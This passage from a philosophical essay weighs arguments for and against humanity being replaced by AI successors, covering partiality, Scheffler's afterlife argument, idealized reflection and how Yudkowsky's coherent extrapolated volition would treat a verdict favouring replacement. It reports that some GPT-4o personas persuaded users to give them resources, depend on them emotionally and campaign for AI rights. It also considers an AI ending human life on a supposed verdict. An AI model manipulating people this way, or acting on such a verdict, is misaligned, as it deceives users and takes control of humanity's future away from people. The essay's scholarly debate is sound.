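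Philosophers disagree about what could justify this bias. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations and finds problems with two of them. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that the bias is justified because people become attached to the valuable things in their lives, and breaking an attachment is painful. This would explain why we favour humans over machines that nobody has met. But it would also be a reason to keep machines that people had lived with for years, and the justification would weaken if people became less attached to the idea of a human future.

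Cohen's bias favours whoever is already there, so unlike racism, it doesn't rank one kind of being above another. If conscious machines had replaced us a thousand years ago, the same bias would lead them not to make way for a new population of humans, even if the humans would do slightly better.

According to Pugh and colleagues, Cohen also accepts that a large enough gain can outweigh this bias and justify a replacement, though we should still mourn what we lose, and he says that justice always comes first. In the invented example about Shiller's argument, replacement offered almost sixteen times as much well-being as another human generation. A mild bias could not outweigh that, and a stronger one would need a stronger defence. Justice might favour the machines too, but only once they existed and could demand a share of the world.

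A more serious limitation is that Cohen's argument protects only what already exists. Violent displacement would destroy billions of valuable people, so the argument clearly counts against it. But a voluntary phasing out would destroy nobody, and the human grandchildren it would prevent do not exist. Pugh and colleagues think Cohen's view may even favour extending and improving present lives over creating new generations. If so, it gives us reason to prolong existing lives as long as we can, but no reason to replace people with more humans when they die.

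The argument extends to the unborn if humanity is an existing thing that outlives its members. Cohen gives the example of All Souls, an Oxford college, which he would not want turned into a different sort of institution even if the new one did more for research. A college can survive the loss of all its present fellows, but only if it elects new ones. If humanity is like this, a generation that had no human children would end something valuable without killing anyone. Pugh and colleagues doubt this, because they think that particular human beings exist but an abstract humanity does not. But we easily understand that a language can die out when children stop learning it, even though none of its speakers is harmed.

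All Souls College has acquired plumbing and electricity, and nobody thinks it has become a different place. Pugh and colleagues call a change "organic" if it respects our shared history with the thing that changes. A slow change can still fail this test, because a glass tower in the middle of the main quadrangle would spoil the college however long the builders took. Pugh and colleagues think longer lives could pass, and that drugs to reduce one husband's pathological envy might preserve a valuable marriage.

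It is much harder to say whether a gradual transformation into machines would pass. Cohen imagined a man who replaces his flesh, including parts of his brain, piece by piece with perfect artificial substitutes, and called this "surely a ghastly scenario". Minsky hoped medicine would make it possible. Although they agree about what would happen to the man, they disagree about whether enough of what we cherish would be left, and we can't settle that by appealing to the word "organic".

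### Scheffler, Frick and artificial heirs

Samuel Scheffler's argument concerns people who have not been born yet. He imagines a catastrophe thirty days after our deaths, which might upset us only because our children and friends would die in it. He therefore adds a second story, in which everyone becomes infertile but the people now alive live out their normal lives. He thinks this would still cause widespread despair, which suggests that we care about the survival of people we have no connection with. Danaher reports that Scheffler thinks we understand a human life as having a place in a continuing chain of lives and generations.

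A preference of this kind is hard to call a prejudice, because it involves no claim that humans are superior to anyone. A scientist who hopes that somebody will continue her research is not judging other species. Her hope is fulfilled only if somebody does continue it, and making her believe that somebody will is not enough. Danaher notes that if a pill gave us a false belief in future generations, we would not think it had solved the problem. A company that promised to leave the world to machines that would carry on our work would therefore have to build machines that really did so, not just persuade us that they would.

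But choosing not to have children differs from being unable to have them, and similarly, someone who chose to phase humanity out might not feel the despair that infertility would cause. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that Scheffler's view makes life a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation depends on the next to give its life meaning, although there will eventually be a last generation. Danaher doubts that the problems of some very distant generation could undermine the value of our lives today, but he thinks Johnston has given us a reason to want the chain of generations to last as long as possible.

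The philosopher Johann Frick thinks humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth sustaining for its own sake and not only because its survival comforts the living or adds more happy people to a total. This view would fill the gap in Cohen's argument, since humanity cannot last long without new human beings. But it might not need many of them. The small communities that Shiller was willing to allow would keep humanity going, so people who agreed with Frick would need a further reason to object if machines took everything else.

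Danaher thinks machines could be part of the chain that Scheffler describes. He replaces Scheffler's "humans" with "human-like beings", who would perceive the world much as we do, share many of our values and pursue similar projects. He argues that genes cannot be what matters, because the infertility story upsets us even though most of the missing children would not have been related to us.

This doesn't quite follow. The children of strangers are not our relatives, but they are still human, so the story shows only that we care about more than our own families. Danaher's better evidence is the dismay he expects us to feel at his own version of the catastrophe story, in which the victims are artificial. Readers who do not feel that dismay have little reason to accept his conclusion.

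Danaher also thinks artificial heirs could be better than human ones at continuing what we care about. They might make discoveries that are beyond us and have more willpower. They would not need air or water, so they could leave for another solar system before the sun destroys the Earth. But Scheffler thinks that many of our values depend on our being vulnerable, and creatures who could not fall ill or die might not understand courage or care as we do. Danaher replies that artificial heirs would still be vulnerable to accidents, violence and the loss of their power supply.

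Danaher is too relaxed about consciousness. He says we can only infer that other people are conscious, and that if artificial heirs behave as though they feel things, we should worry no more about whether they are conscious than we do with human children. But behaviour, including reports of feelings, is weaker evidence of consciousness in a machine than in a child.

Even if Danaher is right, he gives successionists less than they want. He argues only that creating such heirs would make present lives more meaningful, which is one reason among others to create them, and he is happy for human and artificial generations to continue side by side. On his reading, Scheffler's argument still counts against final extinction and against succession by minds that would drop our projects or find them too trivial to continue, but it need not count against phasing humanity out in favour of heirs who would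 go on caring about the same things.

### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery does not accept that heirs like these would be good enough. She agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, and she does not offer one. She says she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family, and that biology has built this preference into her. She would not kill or sterilize her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she thinks successionists are asking her to do something similar to her species.

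A preference gains little justification from being innate. People also seem to have an innate urge to hurt those who oppose them, and most of us try to control it. If evolution had given us a strong dislike of foreigners, this would not excuse racism. The family comparison is more persuasive, because even after careful thought, few people believe they should love other people's children as much as their own. A preference for our species is less certain to survive the same scrutiny. But Panickssery does not need to show that everyone should share her preference, just as a mother does not need to show that strangers should prefer her son.

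Panickssery's story about the chimpanzees and the llamas is persuasive partly because the llamas sterilize the chimpanzees, which would be terrible to do to anyone. If the chimpanzees had grown fond of the llamas and chosen to have no more young, it would be much less clear that anyone had been wronged. Panickssery could still find this sad and refuse to join in, but she would have lost her best reason for stopping others from making that choice.

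She would accept very large changes in humanity if they were gradual, and if each generation came from the one before and endorsed the next. She also considers a computer simulation that runs very fast through many generations of her family's evolution, and then the descendants come out and repopulate the world. She thinks this might be fine if there were definitely no errors and everyone in between had lived a life as real as ours. Each of them would matter for their own sake, so the programmers could not skip straight to the last generation. She is less sure about editing her own genes, one at a time, until she became her own remote descendant, but she thinks she might approve if she could reflect on every step.

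So Panickssery accepts a gradual transformation of the right kind, but not a voluntary phasing out in which people have machines instead of children. The two differ in whether the successors descend from humans, which can be a matter of degree. A mind that began as a scan of a human brain and then changed for a thousand years might have a better claim to be her descendant than a machine designed from scratch, even if they ended up exactly alike.

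Other opponents of successionism compare humanity to people defending their home. They think we may protect our own part of the universe, and go on living and holding power in it, even if somebody proves that another arrangement would be better. We do not have to show that our goals are objectively the best before pursuing them, just as a family can refuse to sell its farm without proving that it grows more wheat than the buyer would.

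People who hold this view often distrust the proofs as well. Suppose someone offers to replace a forest with artificial trees. You say you like the smell of real trees and the sound of the leaves, and he promises trees that smell stronger and rustle more. He could improve everything on your list and still destroy what you loved, because you could not put all of it into words. Anyone who argues that happier or more complex minds should replace us may be making the same mistake. Some changes to a forest could still be improvements, though. Loggers have cut down most of the old redwoods on the American west coast, and a forest with trees that size again might be better than the one there now.

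The comparison with defending a home also creates a problem for its supporters. If humans may pursue their goals without justifying them to anyone, it is hard to see why machines may not do the same, and a powerful machine's goals might include taking everything we have. To avoid this, defenders of humanity need a rule that applies to both sides, such as a right to keep your own property but not to seize anyone else's. This rule would forbid violent displacement, but it would not stop people from handing over power by fairly selling their land and companies to machines until they had nothing left to sell. Preventing that would require limits on what individuals may sell, and some of them would object that the limits violate the same right.

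### How much may we keep for ourselves?

Even those who think partiality is justified usually accept that it has limits. Parents may feed their own children before other people's, but they may not take all the food in town. Similarly, a preference for humanity could justify refusing to die out and keeping enough land and energy for our descendants to live well, without giving us a claim to every star anyone could reach. If conscious machines already existed and needed somewhere to live, it would be hard to defend leaving distant galaxies empty merely because the machines are not human.

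One informal suggestion is to divide the universe by distance. People who want an ordinary human future would get everything within a billion light years of Earth, and those who prefer stranger and possibly more valuable minds would get the rest. This would be generous to humans, since it is far more space than they have ever travelled through. It would not satisfy a strict believer in the total view, but the people who want a human future could reasonably say that they had given up most of the universe.

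As with successors built as insurance, the danger comes before any benefit, because people would have to build these minds on Earth before any could leave. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations on Earth gains nothing from galaxies that no human will ever see, and could reasonably refuse to take even a small risk for them.

No amount of space would resolve some disagreements. Someone who thinks it terrible to create miserable machines will still object if they are created far away, and someone who wants wild animals to go on living as they do cannot share a planet with someone who wants to end their suffering by ending nature. Partiality can explain why each of them may defend their own way of life, but these disagreements are about how others should live.

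## How could idealized reflection come to endorse replacement?

People who defend humanity today might stop defending it after a thousand years of thought. If the engineers' AI reported that humanity, thinking at its best, would want other minds to replace it, people's reflection could have led there in at least five ways. They might have learned new facts, or an impartial argument might have overcome their attachment to their own kind. They might have improved themselves in small steps until they no longer cared about what they had set out to protect. They might have become so much greater than ordinary humans that ordinary human life no longer seemed worth continuing. Or their reflection might have gone wrong, because someone manipulated them or because they wanted to feel at peace with a future they thought they couldn't avoid. We would have good reason to listen in some of these cases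 and none in others, but the AI's conclusion would be the same in all of them.

### Learning that machines can feel

New facts can change what people want without changing their values. Suppose Maria cares deeply about suffering and also wants humanity to survive. She assumes that machines feel nothing, so she never has to choose between the two. In the extrapolation she learns that billions of AI systems are conscious, that they are miserable as long as humans control them, and that humans and free machines could never safely coexist. She may now conclude that machines should replace humans, just as Fred would ask for the other box once he knew where the diamond was.

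If Maria had learned only that the machines were conscious, she would have had a reason to treat them well. Learning that they were unhappy under human control would have given her a reason to free them. She endorsed replacement because she also learned that humans and machines could not share the world. Other discoveries would push her the other way, such as learning that the machines felt nothing or that they would be perfectly happy on Mars.

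She might also learn about her own motives. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, apparently out of kindness. If they could see a printout of all their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and change their mind. Someone who opposes succession might similarly find that they care less about humanity than about not being outranked, and someone who welcomes it might find that they are mostly tired of the people around them.

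Learning new facts about machine welfare is the most respectable way for idealized reflection to come to endorse replacement. Loeb (1995) describes an "epistemic intuition" that what moves us when fully informed is an improvement on what moves us when ignorant or mistaken, and few people would want an AI to act on their mistakes. But these facts would come from a machine, and if they were true, machines would gain the whole world. That is a reason to hesitate, just as we would hesitate to accept a judge's ruling that the judge should inherit a house, even if we had no particular reason to think the judge dishonest.

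### Arguing people out of their attachments

An argument can also persuade people that they have been giving something too much weight. Most of us would see progress in an example from Arbital, where someone wants revenge on the Capulets, Romeo's enemies in Shakespeare's play, until a long talk about how revenge affects civilizations persuades them to give it up.

An argument for replacement could work in much the same way. Suppose Tom accepts all of Derek Shiller's premises but still believes that humanity should not be replaced. If he gives up that belief, he may come to see his love of humanity as something he inherited and never questioned, like a family feud.

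But Tom could just as consistently keep his love of humanity and reject one of the premises, so the result could depend on how the engineers define good thinking. A principle about well-being fits into one sentence and applies to everything, while it is very hard to say exactly what we love about human beings. If the extrapolation rewards simplicity, it will tend to favor the principle. Scientists have a reason to prefer simple theories if the truth about nature is often simple, but it is much less clear that there is a truth about what to care for, or that it is simple.

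Joe Carlsmith gives another reason to be wary of this route in *An even deeper atheism*. He quotes Scott Alexander's point that moral systems mostly agree about everyday life because people designed them to fit the same familiar cases. A utilitarian, a religious believer and a libertarian all think we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But if they take their theories to the extreme, the utilitarian may want to fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer may want everyone to sing songs of praise forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Carlsmith adds that even two kinds of utilitarian can disagree completely. One wants as much bliss as possible, while the other cares only about preventing suffering and might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

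Replacement is far from everyday cases, so an idealized person who endorsed it might have followed a sound argument to a surprising conclusion, or might have applied a rule of thumb far beyond the situations in which it worked. We would have to examine the argument to tell which. It would help to know whether people also accepted what it implied about other questions, such as whether parents should swap their children for happier ones.

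### Improving ourselves a little at a time

People might come to endorse replacement by changing themselves gradually, without any single decisive discovery or argument. CEV extrapolates us towards the people we wish we were, and once we have become those people, we may wish for something else. For example, a woman who loves her family and would be horrified by the end of humanity might want to be less jealous, so the extrapolation makes her less jealous. She then notices that she cares too little about strangers, and corrects that too. Later she asks to be less afraid of death, and then to grieve less over things that have to end. Eventually she is calm and generous, equally fond of every kind of mind, and content for humans to make way for happier beings. Her original self would be appalled by this outcome, even though she approved of each change at the time.

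Small changes can add up quickly, even when no single one seems like a betrayal. If each improvement left her caring 95 per cent as much about humanity's survival as before, she would keep 77 per cent of her original concern after five improvements, but only about 8 per cent after fifty.

If we rejected the result of her reflection whenever the first version of her didn't accept the last, nobody could outgrow a moral error that they would now defend, and Yudkowsky thinks any future with real moral progress will contain things that appal us. A better test might be to take the first version through every step and ask her whether any of them was a mistake. She might say that she wanted relief from the pain of grief but never meant to stop loving people enough to grieve for them. Someone might still find no mistake in any step and hate the result.

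The result might also depend on accidents. Carlsmith jokes that a book, a love affair or indigestion may change someone's heart forever, and that reason might have nothing to do with it. He also quotes Nate Soares's prediction that the first artificial minds will be a tangle of parts, whose behaviour depends on exactly how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this sounds a lot like humans. If the woman had lost her fear of death before she became less tribal, she might have become humanity's fiercest defender. An AI could test for this by running the extrapolation many times with the steps in different orders. If she approved of replacement in only half of the runs, her approval would depend as much on the order of the steps as on her own values.

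### An advisor who thinks we would be better off dead

Philosophers discussed idealized selves long before anyone proposed using AI to model them. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and others suggested, in different ways, that what is good for us is what we would want if we knew all the relevant facts. Rosati (1995) called such views "Ideal Advisor" theories. In these theories, a fully informed version of ourselves is meant to escape our limited perspectives, compare all the lives we could lead, and recommend one.

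*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) explains why this ideal self has to give advice rather than just act on its own wishes. A fully informed person would already know when a film starts and so would never look it up, but the rest of us should look it up before going to the cinema.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that such accounts are unworkable. One of his objections is that an advisor who had known a far better existence might judge its ordinary self so limited as to be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare this with how we might view our own lives after an accident left us with severe brain damage. The contrast with what we had lost might keep us from fairly judging the life that remained. They think the objection also applies to CEV, at least if CEV begins by extrapolating each person separately,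 because a person's extrapolated wishes might then include that person's death.

If everyone's advisor took this view, an AI that followed their advice would end human life for our own good. Alternatively, the advisors might spare the people now alive and ask only that nobody create more of such limited creatures. This would resemble a voluntary phasing out of humanity, but the people being phased out would not have agreed to it.

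One reader of Muehlhauser and Williamson's article replied that an advisor who thought so little of ordinary life should want to raise us to its own level, not kill us. The reader added that this should be possible, because the AI must already have worked out how to turn the ordinary person into the advisor. The reply is good, but it may only replace one kind of succession with another. If the AI raised everybody, there might be no ordinary humans left, and whether humanity had survived would depend on whether these enormous minds were still us. Some people would also refuse the offer, and the advisors might not think their refusal worth respecting.

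Another reader attributed the objection to loss aversion. In experiments, losses typically hurt about two to two and a half times as much as equal gains please, and to an advisor used to a far better life, an ordinary one would be a huge loss. But this can't be the whole explanation, because death would be a bigger loss. If the advisor's life is worth 1,000 and an ordinary life is worth 50, falling to an ordinary life loses 950, while dying loses 1,000. Doubling both figures does not change which is worse. To recommend death, the advisor would have to believe that an ordinary life was worth less than nothing, and there is no obvious reason why knowing a better life should convince it of that. A champion runner might hate to become an average one without thinking that average runners would be better off dead.

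Engineers could also give the advisor plenty of time and any fact it asked for, but no abilities beyond those of a very wise human being, so that a good day in an ordinary life would still seem good to it. A deeper reason for this limit comes from Sobel, who thinks, as Mark Murphy (1999) reports, that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Someone who can never lose anything or run out of time may no longer understand why we treasure a particular afternoon. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* makes the related point that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own.

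The drawback of this repair is that a limited advisor may miss things a less limited one would see, including an excellent reason for humanity to let itself be replaced. It also isn't obvious where the limit should be. If the engineers kept lowering it until the advisor stopped recommending replacement, they would be choosing the answer themselves.

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest organizing the advice differently, adapting an idea from Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of each person, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and some of these versions would vote and make trades in a parliament. This would help with a chain of small improvements, because versions from near the beginning could object to where it ended. It would also mean that no single advisor had to live every possible life in turn, forgetting each before starting the next. Sobel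 thought such an advisor might go mad, or might be unable to judge each life fairly once all the memories came back. But Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that it's less clear how a parliament would deal with the advisor who wishes us dead. If most of the members had risen far above ordinary human life, they might outvote the ones who still enjoyed it. Muehlhauser and Williamson also warn that if most of the lives someone could lead would drive them insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad".

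### Comfort and persuasion

In all these cases people reflect in good faith, even if we doubt their conclusions. Reflection can also go wrong because people want comfort. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit describes how this might already be happening among people who build AI. Most of them know the arguments that AI could be disastrous, but they also want to see themselves as good. They may be sad that machines will outdo humans at everything, and afraid of catastrophe. They want to be on the winning side, and they have learned from the last few centuries that new technology usually makes life better.

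An idea that reconciled all these feelings would have a good chance of spreading whether or not it was true. If machines are our rightful heirs, the people who build them are heroes and nobody needs to grieve. Kulveit thinks such an idea can arise without anyone inventing it on purpose. People combine already popular ideas, such as that machines are our children or that preferring humans is a form of bigotry, and others repeat the combinations that relieve the most discomfort.

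The same thing could happen inside an extrapolation. CEV is supposed to model how people would influence one another as they matured. If the simulated people expected machines to take over, they would have just as much reason to look for comfort, and a thousand years of conversation in which to find it. Greater intelligence might not protect them, because clever people are good at finding arguments for what they already want to believe.

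People might accept replacement only because they think they can't prevent it, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An AI could test for this by extrapolating their views again on the assumption that they could easily prevent replacement. If they then chose not to be replaced, their earlier approval was only resignation.

Manipulation may be harder to detect. Kulveit warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. He says some personas of the chatbot GPT-4o persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, without necessarily having made any philosophical progress. He expects later systems to be much better at persuasion. An extrapolation that exposed people to every argument would also expose them to the most seductive ones. One sign of manipulation is that the method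 would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion, in which case its success gives people no reason to believe the conclusion they reached.

That test is also a problem for humanity's defenders. People who love their home town would usually have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and our attachment to human beings comes from evolution and upbringing, not from a careful comparison with the alternatives. One critic of Kulveit's essay thinks someone could write a very similar essay about the AI safety movement. The critic also considers it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the ideas of people who expect AI doom.

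Attachment to humanity is also comforting. It lets us feel important, and if Samuel Scheffler is right that much of what we do would seem pointless without future people, we have a strong motive to reject any argument against having them. So we can't dismiss successionism merely because it comforts some people.

The two cases differ, though. People loved their children long before anyone built a computer, so that love can't have begun as a way to cope with AI. Kulveit also gives reasons that don't depend on anyone's psychology, for instance that we don't yet understand what we value well enough to risk destroying it. The fairest treatment would be to give idealized people full knowledge of their own motives, as in the green shoes case, and see which of their attachments and arguments survived. Some attachments probably would, since most parents already know that evolution made them love their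 children and still love them.

### What surveys can tell us

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how ordinary people react to some of these considerations. They questioned 2,507 people drawn from the British public, the American public and British students about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone thinks the last is the worst, but people can disagree about which difference is greater. Someone who cares mainly about the deaths will say the difference between the first two outcomes, while someone who cares mainly about humanity's future will say the difference between the last two, because only the last rules out recovery.

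Fewer than a quarter of those who read the basic version thought extinction was uniquely bad in this way. The proportion rose to a little under half when the victims were zebras, and by about as much when the catastrophe made people infertile without killing them. It also rose when the researchers asked people to think about the long-term consequences. A clear majority found extinction uniquely bad if humanity would otherwise have built a utopia.

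These results suggest that many people care about humanity's future but don't think of it while they are picturing billions of deaths. Calmer versions of the story made more people object, which is modest evidence against the idea that people would grow indifferent to human extinction once they thought calmly about it. But the answers about utopia suggest that people care how good the future is, and a successionist could say that machines would build a better one. The scenarios contained no successors, so we can't tell whether the people who regretted losing a human utopia would have accepted a machine utopia instead.

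Even a survey that asked directly about replacement by AI would not show what people would endorse after full reflection. If a few words about zebras or infertility can change so many people's answers, their first answers were not firm, and there is no reason to think their second answers would be final. Each version of the question draws attention to one or two considerations for a few minutes, whereas an idealized person would weigh thousands together, argue about them with everyone else, and perhaps change in character. Surveys can still show which considerations people respond to now, and an AI would need that information as a starting point.

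### Would the verdict have any authority?

Suppose the engineers have checked for resignation and manipulation, and the AI still reports that humanity would endorse its own replacement. How seriously they should take this report depends on what reflection is supposed to do.

If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, reflection is a way to discover them, and its verdict is only as good as evidence as the reflection is reliable. Suppose the engineers begin by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that replacement would be right. They believe a good extrapolation would have an 80 per cent chance of endorsing replacement if it were right and a 20 per cent chance if it were wrong. After reading that the extrapolation endorsed replacement, they should more than triple their estimate, to about 17 per cent, which is still far too low for most people to stake everyone's descendants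 on. If the extrapolation were equally likely to endorse replacement in both cases, their estimate should stay at 5 per cent.

Arbital records the view that we may be basically confused about what is right, so we should let a superintelligence figure it out instead of relying on human reflection. Yudkowsky believed something similar when he was young. He expected any superintelligence to understand what was right better than humans could, and then to do it, so he didn't think its designers needed to give it the right goals. If it had decided that humanity should be replaced, he would have had little ground to object.

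Yudkowsky later came to see this as a serious mistake, because a machine could know what was right without wanting to do it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a general version of this idea, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If he is right, a superintelligence that favoured replacement might have discovered a moral truth, or it might only want to use our atoms for something else. Yudkowsky's change of mind is why CEV starts from human wishes.

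Many philosophers doubt that there are moral truths of this independent kind. Some think that what is valuable for a person simply is whatever they would care about after ideal reflection. This seems to give ideal reflection complete authority, since it can't get the answer wrong if it is what makes the answer right. But it also makes it harder to explain why we should idealize anyone. We replace a clock's battery because the clock can show the wrong time. If whatever it showed were automatically correct, there would be no point in replacing the battery.

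Somebody would also have to decide which kind of reflection counts as ideal. We can't leave that decision to our idealized selves, because we would first have to decide which selves those are. People's later approval of how they reflected is little evidence that it was ideal, since cult members who have become fanatics are usually grateful to the cult. Asking people as they are now may not settle the question either, because they disagree with one another and are often unsure what they want.

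On this view, living people have to choose which of their possible selves to trust, and they need not trust one that favours replacement. A man who learned that a certain kind of reflection would turn him into a tyrant could reject that kind of reflection instead of concluding that tyranny was right for him. But if people reject every verdict they dislike, they can never learn anything unwelcome about their own values. A slave-owner could have used the same reasoning to reject reflection that would have turned him into an abolitionist.

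Muehlhauser and Williamson defend a less ambitious role for CEV. They see it as a way for an AI to learn reasonably well what people value, not as a definition of value, so it can be imperfect as long as the resulting world is good to live in. This is sensible for most purposes. If an AI slightly misjudged how much people like music, it would do little harm, and they could complain. But if it misjudged whether they wanted to go on existing, the harm could be irreparable, so a reasonably good approximation may not be good enough for this question.

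Humanity might also reach no single verdict. Arbital suggests that nearly all extrapolated humans might agree that they don't want to become paperclips, even if they never agree about the best pizza toppings. Replacement by wise and happy machines could be another question on which they never agree. Carlsmith reports Yudkowsky's view that failed predictions let us correct false beliefs about the world, but nothing in the world corrects a mind's goals in the same way. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why an AI that seems kind in familiar situations might want something terrible after reflecting, and Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't apply to humans too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future in which people repeated the same perfect experience forever. Yudkowsky considers such a future close to worthless, and it is not obvious that more thought would lead him and them to agree.

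Bostrom offers some hope by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Although they seem to have had little in common, he points out that their brains were nearly identical and that they were close neighbours among all possible minds. Human beings may therefore end up much closer to one another than to any machine. But Carlsmith worries that even small differences could grow very large when people make their values consistent and pursue them to the limit. He describes convergence among most people as a strong and convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence.

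If it is false, someone could conclude that nobody else can be trusted with the future, or even that he can't trust his own later self. Carlsmith describes this attitude without sharing it. He thinks a great many people, if they ran the universe, would produce something far better than paperclips. He also points out that we have never needed to share ultimate goals to live together, partly because nobody has had enough power to impose theirs on everyone else. An AI that carried out one verdict on behalf of all humanity would remove this protection. Without such an AI, people could disagree about succession for centuries, with some joining the machines and others raising human children.

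## What would coherent extrapolated volition do with such a verdict?

An AI that followed CEV would probably not replace humanity just because most extrapolated people favoured it. Yudkowsky's 2004 text sets out how firmly humanity must want something before the AI acts, and his rules make it much easier to stop a change than to order one. Most verdicts in favour of replacement would fail these rules. But he came to doubt them, and by the end of the text he treats them as optional.

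### Distance, spread and muddle

Before the AI combines people's extrapolated wishes, it has to judge how much it can rely on each one. Yudkowsky suggests three measures for this, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace with something better.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person. At short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation, as Fred would about the diamond. At medium distance, the wish would seem obvious to them only after a long education and a lot of argument. At long distance, they could make no sense of it. A wish can therefore outrage someone without being distant. Most people horrified by replacement understand what it is, so its distance depends on the reasons that led their extrapolated selves to want it. Maria, who changed her mind because of what she learned about conscious machines, could explain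 her reasons to her earlier self in an afternoon. An advisor who had spent a thousand years as a much greater kind of mind might have reasons that no living person could follow.

Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Someone might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on unforeseeable events. Uncertainty about individuals need not make the total uncertain. Yudkowsky imagines, for example, an AI that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with some proposal. Support for replacement might be harder to predict, because people influence one another. If 90 per cent of humanity came to favour it in half of the AI's simulations and only 10 per cent in the other half, the average would be 50 per cent, but the spread would be enormous.

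Muddle is self-contradiction. In Yudkowsky's example, a person would not want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. People could easily be muddled about succession. Someone might be ashamed of humanity for standing in the way of better minds if it survived, and heartbroken if it gave way to them.

When there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI is supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

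### Why "no" is easier than "yes"

Yudkowsky uses *coherence* to mean strong agreement among many people whose wishes are predictable and consistent, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence grows as more people agree, and as they feel more strongly or have more settled convictions. It shrinks as more people disagree, though muddled opponents count for less. *Influence* is what the AI does to serve wishes that cohere.

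The AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" It needs more agreement for actions that exclude more of the future. Forbidding anyone to turn the Earth into paperclips takes relatively little consensus because nearly everything else remains possible, while ordering everyone to live in a copy of Venice takes a great deal because it excludes almost everything else. Distance, spread and muddle also weaken positive commands faster than they weaken warnings.

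Yudkowsky illustrates this with cheesecake. If the AI extrapolates people far enough, they may become too powerful and alien for us to understand. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that these distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can grasp. He thinks the AI should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but he doesn't think it should encourage us to fill our lives with cheesecake. If our distant selves valued machine minds in this way, the AI would have a reason to protect any such minds that already existed, but little reason to replace us with them.

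A successionist could try to get around this by rewording the command as a warning. Instead of telling the AI to replace humanity, our distant selves might beg us to stop having human children, out of pity for anyone who had to live such a limited life. This warning would need at least as much agreement as a positive command, because Yudkowsky's rule depends on how much an instruction excludes, and a ban on human births would exclude nearly every future that people have hoped for. Narrower warnings, such as one against having children who would inherit a painful disease, would need much less agreement, so an AI would have to watch for a long series of them that together amounted to a ban.

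### Sixty per cent in favour

Suppose the AI extrapolates everyone alive and finds that 60 per cent mildly favour replacement, for reasons their present selves could not understand. Another 10 per cent strongly oppose it, for reasons anyone can follow, such as wanting their grandchildren to have a home. The remaining 30 per cent are evenly split and roughly cancel out.

Yudkowsky gives no formula for combining these wishes, but he says that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Suppose a strong wish counts five times as much as a mild one. If the AI ignored distance, replacement would lead by 60 to 50. If long distance cut the weight of a positive command by four-fifths, replacement would lose by 12 to 50.

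The result depends on the numbers chosen. If a strong wish counted only twice as much as a mild one, and long distance only halved a command's force, replacement would lead by 30 to 20. That lead would not amount to coherence, because a tenth of humanity would still be strongly and intelligibly opposed, and an irreversible change to everyone's future is the kind of action that needs the most agreement.

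The AI would therefore probably not replace anyone. It would leave humanity's options open and wait, without treating the opponents' view as humanity's settled wish, since only a minority holds that view firmly. Yudkowsky later explained that where extrapolation could lead to several outcomes, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". A satisficing future is good enough, though it may not be the best.

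Keeping options open can require the AI to act. If a company started replacing people by force, the AI would have reason to stop it, because the company would be closing off every future with humans in it. The AI would have no such reason to silence successionists or prevent them from studying machine consciousness. Successionists could complain that this approach resolves every doubt in humanity's favour, and that waiting also harms people, such as those who would have wanted to become posthuman but die before the question is settled. Both complaints are fair, but the defence is that humanity could still choose replacement later, and couldn't undo it once it had happened.

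### Four variations

Near-unanimity would make the case for replacement much stronger. Suppose 97 per cent of extrapolated people strongly favoured it and the rest hardly cared. That would be as much coherence as anyone could hope for, but we might still not understand their reasons. Yudkowsky says we should demand "much higher standards of predictability and coherence" before trusting such an instruction, but he does not say how high.

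His clearest statement on the subject comes from a thought experiment about terrorists who are programming a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. He asks what advice he and the terrorists would give each other, because he thinks everyone should follow advice that would also keep their enemies from making their worst mistakes. He expects both sides to accept extrapolation to medium distance. Beyond that, he thinks they would let people's medium-distance selves decide how much to trust their more distant ones. He could imagine handing the world to a volition he didn't understand, but he would want "a comprehensible reason" for doing so, because otherwise, he says, it would be hard to remember why he cared.

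A patient who knows no biochemistry can still understand why she should trust a surgeon with good training and a good record. Our distant selves might also have been right about many questions that we could check. But a good record on medicine or physics would show only that they knew a lot, not that they still cared about human life the way we do.

It is also unclear why people's wishes would converge on replacement in particular. Yudkowsky hopes wishes will cohere because those of people who hate one another cancel out, while those of people who love everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. If reflection made everybody more loving, they might together favor treating both humans and machines well. They would favor replacement only if they also believed that the world could not hold both.

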